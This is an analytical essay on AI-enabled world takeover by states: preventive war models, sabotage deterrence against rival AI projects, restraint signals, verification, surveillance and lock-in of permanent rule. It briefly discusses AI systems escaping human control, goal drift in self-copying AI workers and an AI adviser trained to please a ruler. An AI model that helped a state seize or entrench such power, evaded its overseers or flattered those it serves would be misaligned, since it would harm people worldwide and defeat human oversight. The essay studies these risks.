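Governments could gain less destructive ways to stop a rival. A president who would never order the bombing of 70 cities might agree to damage a rival's data centres with software, especially if nobody died and nobody could prove who had done it. If such attacks kept every other country from building advanced AI, he would have a large part of a singleton's power without fighting a war. The American record offers little reassurance about this, because Truman had no such option.

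### What advocates of American leadership want

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first developer of superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily, and could then stop every other AI programme by threats or force. People who hold this belief expect humans to keep control of the AI.

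Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid such an attack. He wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that it will win. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs, and the adversaries would accept limits on the technology. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies might turn their superiority in AI into a lasting advantage, and called the hopeful version of this an "eternal 1991".

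Neither of them proposes that Washington govern the world. In 1991 the United States was a hegemon, though its rivals could still become stronger. But to make its 1991 position permanent, it would have to stop them from ever catching up. Aschenbrenner's deal would also need an enforcer that no signatory could resist. A country with that power would be close to a singleton, even if it let other countries choose their own taxes and laws.

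The deal resembles the Baruch Plan. In both, the United States offers to share a technology while it still has the advantage, and asks its rivals to give up the chance of an equal weapon. Stalin refused the Baruch Plan, and Truman did not force him to accept it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the newer offer would work better. They say Aschenbrenner assumes that China will not attack first, and that Washington could intimidate Beijing or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power inside the United States.

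*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a similar strategy, a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and takes unilateral control of its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher based it on the writings of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and think it carries a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of harmful lock-in, in which those in power could keep their rule or values in place indefinitely. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to such development, so they are not neutral about the alternatives.

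Fear of China is central to the case for American leadership. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies him, and that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States. In September 2026 he argued that democracies could slow their AI development only as much as their lead allowed. He wrote that a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that Amodei expects AI to transform science and perhaps escape human control, yet assumes that in Chinese hands it would remain an obedient tool of an ordinary state.

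Advocates of democratic leadership have aims beyond defence. The Decoder reports that Amodei also wants to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders could reasonably read this as a plan to overthrow them.

### What the American government says

Officials in both major U.S. parties have taken the idea of a decisive advantage seriously. President Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration says it is pursuing global AI dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The publication Transformer reports that the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports came partly from a belief that the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

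"Dominance" can mean anything from selling the most software to having the strongest army, so a government that seeks it has not declared a wish to rule other countries. American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner of the race to rule the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival the equipment, so the administration may not believe its own language, or it may care more about the sales.

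A government's declared aims are a poor guide to what it would do with a power it does not yet have. The United States government had no policy on the use of atomic bombs in 1940, and in 1945 it destroyed two cities with them.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that characterized the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting world dominance.

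Beijing's published goals are ambitious but mostly economic. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a 2025 policy called for AI throughout industry, science and public services. That year China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of these documents sets out a plan to subdue other countries, though a government with such a plan would be unlikely to publish it.

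There are some signs of change. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has said AGI is its primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list it among the companies now aiming for superintelligence. A company's goals are not state policy, but the state could adopt them. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

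### How far governments control their AI companies

In 1946 Congress gave a government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's bomb materials and the factories that made them. Truman did not need a company's permission to use a bomb. An American president who wanted to use today's leading AI models would need help from the companies that own them, or a way to compel it.

American law gives the president some power over AI companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require a company to fill its orders before those of other customers. It is less clear whether the government could make a company hand over a model or remove its safeguards. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A president might ignore such a ruling or persuade Congress to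 change the law, but either would take time and attract attention.

The companies may also refuse some kinds of work. Amodei says that democracies should never use AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, though Anthropic has a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. A company's refusal would matter most if it were far ahead, because the government couldn't turn to a willing competitor with a nearly equal model. A takeover would also be most feasible in that situation.

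AI companies could also influence governments. Amodei ranks them as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, know best how to use the models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. A government that depended on one of these companies for weapons and advice might be only nominally in charge.

The Chinese government has more control over its companies. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's sale of more than $30 billion in shares two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese courts would be very unlikely to protect an AI company from a government order.

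So far, Beijing has let its companies release many of their best models with open weights. A government preparing to conquer the world with AI would have a strong reason to stop these releases. An end to them could be one of the few public signs that Beijing had changed its aims, though it might only mean that the companies wanted more revenue.

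## How rivals could prevent a takeover

States that feared a takeover could go to war early, sabotage the leading state's AI projects, cut off its supplies or form an alliance against it. The leading state could try to prevent this by promising restraint, and all the states could agree to limits. Most of these responses have to work before the leading state gains its advantage, so the other states need warning and time.

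### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

Two states that both want a territory can usually do better by dividing it than by fighting, since war destroys things they both value. But bargaining can fail if one side is about to become much stronger, as the political scientists James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), and Robert Powell, in 2006, explained. The rising state may offer a generous deal now, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

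Suppose the disputed stake is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war this year and p′ from next year on, and it would lose c by fighting. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, where δ is the discount factor. Holding the stake forever is therefore worth 1/(1−δ), which is ten times its yearly value if δ = 0.9.

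Fighting now is therefore worth p/(1−δ) − c. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake this year, which is worth 1. After that it will offer only as much as the declining state could gain by fighting later, which may be nothing. The declining state fights if

p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ × max(0, p′/(1−δ) − c)

With p = 0.5, p′ = 0 and δ = 0.9, war now is worth 5 − c to the state and peace is worth at most 1. The state therefore fights only if its losses from war, c, are less than four times what the whole stake is worth in a year.

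| Chance of winning this year | Chance from next year on | The state fights if war costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 4 years of the stake |
| 50% | 40% | 4 years of the stake |
| 50% | 43% | 1.3 years of the stake |
| 50% | 45% | it never fights |

In this model, a state that would lose four years' worth of the stake in a war would gain nothing by fighting with a 40% chance of winning. Its rival could then take everything, so a fall to 40% is as dangerous as a fall to zero. A slow decline is much safer. If a state's chances fell by five percentage points a year, reaching zero after ten years, it would never fight, because each year's concessions could make up for that year's loss. An intelligence explosion that lasted months would leave no time for such a series of bargains.

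### Nuclear war and the fear of destruction

A nuclear state should give way if the stake is a province or a share of world trade, because a nuclear war would do far more harm than losing either for four years. Governments have still considered preventive attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, though China had no bomb until 1964 and so could not have retaliated with one.

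A state that expects its rival to destroy it has more to lose by waiting. Let D be the value of survival, measured in years of the stake, and q the chance that the leader would destroy the state once it could. Suppose also that losing a war now would mean destruction. With the same numbers as before (p = 0.5, p′ = 0 and δ = 0.9), the state fights if

c < 4 + (0.9q − 0.5) × D

where c is now the cost of war apart from destruction. If survival is worth 100 years of the stake, a state that is certain of destruction (q = 1) will accept a war that costs it 44 years. At q = 0.6 it will accept only 8, and at q = 0.5 it will not fight at all. Fear of annihilation can therefore discourage a war as well as cause one. A small change in what the weaker state believes about the leader's intentions could decide which.

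The weaker state might also hope to keep the war small by attacking only data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes an attack less likely. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

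In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that the state with AGI knows what it has, while the others have to guess. If they are right, the leader might attack first, striking the second-place project as a step towards a takeover.

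In their framework, the danger depends on how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later version of the paper, which finds attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind may feel it can still catch up. Clark points out that advisers who persuade leaders of how powerful AI may become could make those leaders more willing to attack.

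### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. If every state expects its rivals to disable any AI project that might give it a monopoly on power, they argue, no state will attempt one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already describes the relations between the leading AI powers. A rival could go through several stages:

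1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centres or power stations.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

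They expect that bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong without interference, so a developer might never realize that sabotage had caused a model's disappointing performance.

The target would struggle to protect itself. No existing defence can shield an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, or a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

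The proposal depends on keeping AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, and compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities, explain which actions would lead to which responses, and allow inspections, so that no state bombs a data centre that only runs a chatbot. AI systems could eventually do the inspections and reveal only whether a site is following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

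*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily observe the project's desert compound, and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The paper also argues that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish and then accept its orders.

### Whether sabotage would work

Nuclear deterrence works even if the victim notices the attack late, because its submarines can retaliate afterwards. But sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so the rival must detect the project, recognise the danger and act in time.

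China could probably learn a good deal about American AI projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges that the United States is unlikely to have good enough security to hide the projects' technical progress from Chinese intelligence. It adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are wrong, China could have accurate reports from inside an American laboratory and fail to understand their significance.

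Rivals would also struggle to decide which activity should trigger an attack. An intelligence explosion in software could take place on computers that a company already owns, so satellites might show no change. A training run for a commercial product may look much like one that leads to superintelligence. A state that attacked every large run would be constantly at war, but waiting for proof might leave it too little time to act. If AI took six months to go from human level to superintelligence, for example, a rival that needed two months to notice and another to decide would have only three left to act.

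Sabotage also has to cause enough delay. If a project is seven months ahead, an attack that delays it by one month leaves it six months ahead. Deleting a model achieves little if its owner has a copy elsewhere. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, but the owner would know it was an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

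Many analysts have similar doubts. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney responded to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025. The same month David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out changes he thought the proposal needed before it could deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They cite differing views, including those of Abecassis and those in a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

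Some of this uncertainty helps deterrence, because a government may not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a rival has even a one-in-three chance of ruining. But the threat may weaken when other states need it most. A country with much better AI could use it to find and repair flaws in its own computers while breaking into everyone else's. It could then sabotage its rivals with little fear of retaliation, and the threat of sabotage would protect its monopoly.

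*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the proposal compelling but objects to relying on threats of preventive war, and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, as Clark quotes it, recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and colleagues want the opposite. Hardened data centres would give rivals less reason to start a war, but would also make it easier for a government that intended to take over the world to finish its work.

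### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American superintelligence project before it was finished, if two beliefs usually held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. China and Russia might then think that a limited attack, with software, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project succeed.

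They describe three situations in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do. But in that case they are not racing, so the United States has no need to.
- Its rivals do not know how close the project is. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because others could watch its energy use, buildings, suppliers and staff.
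- Its rivals expect to win the race themselves. The two sides must then be nearly level, and neither has time to spare for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. The United States would gain no lead if spies could steal its research, but preventing theft would give rivals more reason to attack, and keeping the whole project in one place for security would make it easier to destroy. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require extremely fast progress, and that developers are most likely to lose control of their AI when progress is that fast.

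The argument is good against people who want to race for safety, but weaker against a government that wants to rule, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, not conquest. A government that wanted a takeover would welcome its rivals' failure to understand the technology and go ahead because of it. Such a failure is plausible, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect.

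Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This is the version that fits their description. Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round if the first figure belongs to the player in the row.) A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability x should do so too if

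10x > 2x + (1 − x)

which is true whenever x is above one ninth, or about 11%. On these numbers, even very weak trust is enough.

The result depends on what a state would gain by racing alone. If it gained 9 instead of 2, it would do better to hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that the other would too. If it gained 12, it would do better to race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND researchers used that term in the title of their model of the race, which weighs the benefits of being first against the risks. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation might become possible once a model included shared dangers such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend. The models do little to settle the disagreement, because people who think the winner would control the world safely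 will put in a high value for winning, and people who expect war or loss of control will put in a low one.

Fear of a rival can also make racing look sensible to a government that knows the danger. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

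Rendall and colleagues emphasise that at most one country can win such a race and that it might not be the United States. Racing could also start a war that neither side had planned. Military AI would leave less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. One side might already have secretly broken into the other's computers, so both could expect to win. Taiwan, which China claims, produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, so a race would make a dispute there more dangerous. In their essays, Kreps and colleagues consider whether this kind of competition is riskier than the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

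### Alliances and embargoes

The other states could try to build a superintelligence of their own by sharing computers. If the United States were the leader, an alliance of every other country would be only about five months closer to catching up than China alone. The United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025, three times as much as all other countries combined. At the recent rate of growth, that is a lead of about 11 months over the rest of the world and 16 months over China. Much of the equipment outside the United States also belongs to American companies or is in countries that depend on American protection.

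A joint project that included the leader would avoid this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international consortium, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and reminiscent of the Baruch Plan, but say that policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. An alliance against China would start from a much better position, because it could include both the United States and the countries that make the most advanced chips. Either group's members would have to trust one another with the result. The historical study by Wohlforth and his colleagues found that threatened states often left the fighting to others, which is some reason for pessimism.

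An embargo can slow a leader that relies on foreign suppliers. The Netherlands could stop selling the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan could stop selling the chips. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chip. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, and it suspended the ban in November 2025.

An embargo on chips and the minerals used to make them would not stop computers that are already running. A country six months from superintelligence may already have all the chips it needs, as well as stockpiles of the minerals. Its rivals would have to impose the embargo a year or more earlier, when the danger was less certain and their own companies still wanted the sales.

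An embargo can also cause the war it was supposed to prevent. In the summer of 1941 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan had enough for perhaps two years, and its leaders chose to attack in December instead of waiting until their navy could no longer fight. A state that lost its chip supply during an AI race might similarly decide to attack while it still could.

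A country can also prepare for a rival's breakthrough without trying to stop it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Smaller countries could do some of this too, for instance by keeping essential services running when their networks fail. This would make them harder to conquer, though it might not be enough against weapons nobody has yet imagined.

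### How a leader could promise restraint

The leader also has reason to reassure its rivals, since they might attack it preventively even if it never meant to conquer anyone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They do not assume that such an advantage is possible, only that rivals fear it.

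Rivals have two reasons to doubt a country's promise not to dominate them. First, the country's incentives change when it becomes far more powerful, so a penalty that would hurt it today may seem trivial later. Second, its leaders may be replaced, or may change their minds once they could dominate everyone. Making a statement requires no sacrifice, so Patell and Guest look at signals that do.

| Type of signal | When the state pays | Example | Why a state that plans conquest might still send it |
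|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | Conquest may be worth more than its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money to show good faith | It gains even more than a peaceful state by avoiding an early war |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for the upkeep of a base abroad | The same reason |
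| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | Placing assets with a third party | The assets may be worth less than conquest |

Sunk and instalment costs work badly here because they do not change what the state will want to do after it wins. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, since a state that broke its word would lose something concrete. However, the deposit would have to be enormous and stay out of reach of a state that might be able to seize almost anything.

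The leader could go further and make conquest impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or AI that refuses to help conquer another country even when its own government orders it to. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and the guarantee would reassure rivals only if they knew that the models they had seen were safe and that no secret ones existed. An AI that seems harmless might also invent something the military could use, or help build a successor without the same limits.

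For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. American companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Special hardware might one day prevent AI from having certain abilities, but could take several years to develop. Regular diplomacy would let rivals see whether American aims were changing. The companies' independence from the government would do little by itself to reassure rivals. After a Google DeepMind program mastered Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

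These measures may not have to be perfect. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy others. If the rival thinks each step is 50% likely, given the ones before, it will put the chance of destruction at 12.5%, well below the roughly 50% above which the state in the earlier example would fight. Reassurance might therefore work well in the early years of a race, when all three doubts remain, but it would be much harder once the advantage was obvious.

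Signals of restraint do more to prevent war than to prevent conquest, because an aggressive government has strong reason to imitate a peaceful one until it is powerful enough to conquer its rivals. Rivals that trusted those signals would lose their best chance to stop it. Only a guarantee that removed its ability to conquer would protect them.

### Verified agreements and talks between the United States and China

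Countries could agree that none of them will build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could be self-enforcing, because no state that even moderately trusted the others would want to break it. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, arguing that armies want the dangerous abilities a treaty would ban, and that without inspections or the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

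Inspectors must see enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that they learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and when the technology is not spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

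Ordinary AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence. Their argument is convincing for a project with its own buildings, but less so for a company that trains its models in the data centres that serve its customers. Katzke and Futerman also accept that control would become harder if developers could divide training among many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so inspecting large data centres may only delay it.

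Rendall and colleagues see better prospects for sharing research on safety. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Similarly, no government benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Shared research would make a disaster less likely whoever won, but it would not stop the winner from dominating the others. It might also give a government more confidence to go ahead.

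The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither meeting produced limits on how capable a country's AI could become, or a way to inspect its data centres. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step.

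## Whether the victor could keep control

To create a singleton, a government that had beaten every rival would still have to stop them all from rearming. It would also have to govern, or at least supervise, about eight billion people, pass power to successors who wanted to keep it, and prevent revolts by its own generals, provinces and machines.

### The manpower of an occupation

Keeping control of a conquered country can take many soldiers and police, as the American-led occupation of Iraq shows. The invaders reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. That summer they had about 170,000 soldiers in a country of roughly 25 million, or nearly seven per thousand inhabitants, and could not suppress the insurgency that followed. In 1995 James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, had found that the hardest counterinsurgency campaigns, such as the British ones in Malaya and Northern Ireland, took about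 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave that figure as a rough minimum.

Iraq passed this threshold in late 2007, when it had about 180,000 foreign troops and 440,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, or 22 per thousand residents. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, counted about 26,000 civilians killed that year and 10,000 the next. The extra troops were only part of the reason for the drop, because the United States had also begun paying about 100,000 mostly Sunni fighters, many of them former insurgents, to change sides. The last American units left in December 2011. In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul from a much larger Iraqi force, which fled.

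At 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants, the United States would need about 157 million to hold the rest of the world. It has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Even if it recruited local forces in the same proportion as in Iraq, it would need about 45 million Americans, more than one in eight.

A victor can need far fewer soldiers if the defeated cooperate. The Allies occupied Japan in 1945 with about five soldiers per thousand people and met almost no violence, because the emperor had ordered his subjects to surrender and Japanese officials went on running the country. A victor that left other governments in place would mainly need inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries with a few hundred inspectors. But, as Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the agency can withhold help with civilian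 nuclear power but cannot use force. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. A world government would have to back its inspectors with a believable threat in every country at once, and they would have to check computers and biology laboratories as well as uranium.

### Automated policing and surveillance

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for 16.4 million people, and nearly twice as many informers. Monitoring the whole world at the same ratio would take about 45 million full-time staff. AI could do most of their work by reading every message, tracking every face across cameras and noticing when someone's habits changed.

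Suppose one person in 100,000, or 80,000 people, is plotting against the world government. An automated system that identifies 99% of plotters and wrongly accuses 0.1% of everyone else would accuse about 79,000 plotters and eight million innocent people, so only one accusation in a hundred would be right. Human detectives would need years to investigate eight million suspects, while AI might need days. A second check, equally accurate but based on different evidence, would leave about 8,000 innocent people under suspicion and still catch 78,000 plotters. Together, the two checks would miss about 1,600 plotters, who could be dangerous if some of them commanded troops.

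Bostrom thinks wider use of cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form. Encryption would protect messages in transit, but a camera in the room or a compromised phone could still capture them.

The victor would also need a force to make arrests. If robots could replace soldiers and work around the clock, about 50 million of them might do the work of 157 million people on eight-hour shifts. Building that many would take five to ten years at the rate of 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year that Denain and Rivière thought plausible by the end of 2030, though robots that built other robots could shorten the wait. Armed drones would be available sooner, but they can kill suspects more easily than they can search buildings.

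Experts disagree about how much surveillance would prolong a regime. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the chapter on nanotechnology warns that a state that knew its people's every movement would have more power than the most repressive regimes in history. In the next chapter, "The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan argues in effect that such regimes were already safe from their subjects. For example, after Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

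The fall of East Germany supports Caplan. The Stasi was still watching the population in the autumn of 1989, but Moscow declined to send troops, and East German leaders and officers were reluctant to fire on the crowds. Armed machines would have made the officers' reluctance irrelevant, but the leaders would still have been reluctant to give the order.

### Succession

Caplan argues that totalitarian governments, which try to remake every part of their subjects' lives, ended because later leaders relaxed them. Stalin and Mao held power securely until they died, even while millions of their people starved. Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping relaxed the system in better times because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to it. Caplan thinks officials lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off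 contact, as Albania did, but it would then learn nothing from abroad and fall behind its rivals.

A totalitarian government of the whole world would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it. Bostrom similarly argues that people could not emigrate from a bad singleton and that no neighbour would correct its failures.

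Even so, small risks add up over many successions. The table's assumptions are that rulers last 20 years on average and that each succession carries the same independent risk.

| Chance that each successor keeps the system | Chance that it survives 200 years | Chance that it survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Caplan suggests several technologies that could help a regime keep control. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics before they rose in the party, and genetic screening might keep independent-minded people out of it. Drugs that stopped ageing would make changes of leader rare, and he thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had had such drugs.

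His evidence is thin, as he admits, because the Soviet bloc's regimes collapsed together and count as little more than one case. It also concerns the end of totalitarian policies, not the end of a government's power. Deng abandoned most of Mao's programme, but the Communist Party still rules China. A singleton could likewise change its policies with every ruler and remain a singleton. But a lack of foreign rivals has not always kept a government in power. Qin had no major rival left after 221 BCE, yet revolts destroyed it within fifteen years, soon after the first emperor died.

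### How AI could make rule permanent

The fullest case that the victor could keep control is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought dates to October 2022. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

The founders' goals have to stay the same. People have usually passed on their aims in writing, which later readers reinterpret. The US Supreme Court held in 1896 that the constitution's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that the same words forbade it in schools. An AI that understood what the founders wanted could apply their aims to cases they had never imagined. Simulated copies of the founders' brains could do the same, if anyone learned how to make them. Assadi adds that AI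 need not age or die, and that its owners could copy it exactly and restore an earlier version if its goals began to drift.

Someone also has to enforce the goals. A government could replace its soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that all had the same goals and checked one another for signs of change. No younger generation of officials with different values would then take over.

The system must also survive disasters. Suppose a government keeps ten copies of its controlling AI in different places. Each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and the surviving copies replace any lost ones before the next year begins. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Over a billion years, the chance is about one in 100 billion. But a flaw shared by all ten copies could ruin them together, however far apart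 they are.

Dictatorships have been poor at foreseeing disasters. Caplan cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and explains that people under dictators are afraid to report bad news. An AI adviser would not have this fear unless its makers trained it to please the ruler.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers set up and equip to defend itself. A victorious government could be as powerful but have many more unwilling subjects. Their claim also depends on AI that reliably keeps the goals people give it, which nobody can yet build.

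Holden Karnofsky also thinks lock-in is a serious possibility, but he listed it among the weakest parts of his argument that this may be the most important century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he calls his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but experiments cannot yet test its claims because the technology it discusses does not exist.

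### What could break a world government up

A government would have to agree on its goals before it could lock them in. A president, his generals and the heads of the AI project might all want permanent rule but disagree about how to use it. Each would know that whoever wrote the AI's instructions would win every later argument, so the government could be most at risk of splitting in the months before lock-in. Some might oppose lock-in itself, either to leave the future open or to avoid binding themselves to their current goals.

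Values could also drift without anyone intending it. Assadi describes how digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve under competition. The versions that worked hardest or won the most resources would become more common, and their goals might gradually replace those of their makers. A world government that ran its economy with billions of AI workers would have to prevent this. It could forbid them to change, which would slow progress, but that would matter less once the government had no rivals.

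In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation among independent states, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this. Like Bostrom, he sees a long trend towards larger political units, but he points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He adds that even a world government that lasted a million years would occupy only a tiny part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. He offers no probability, and argues only that ruling out continued competition would require great confidence about the future.

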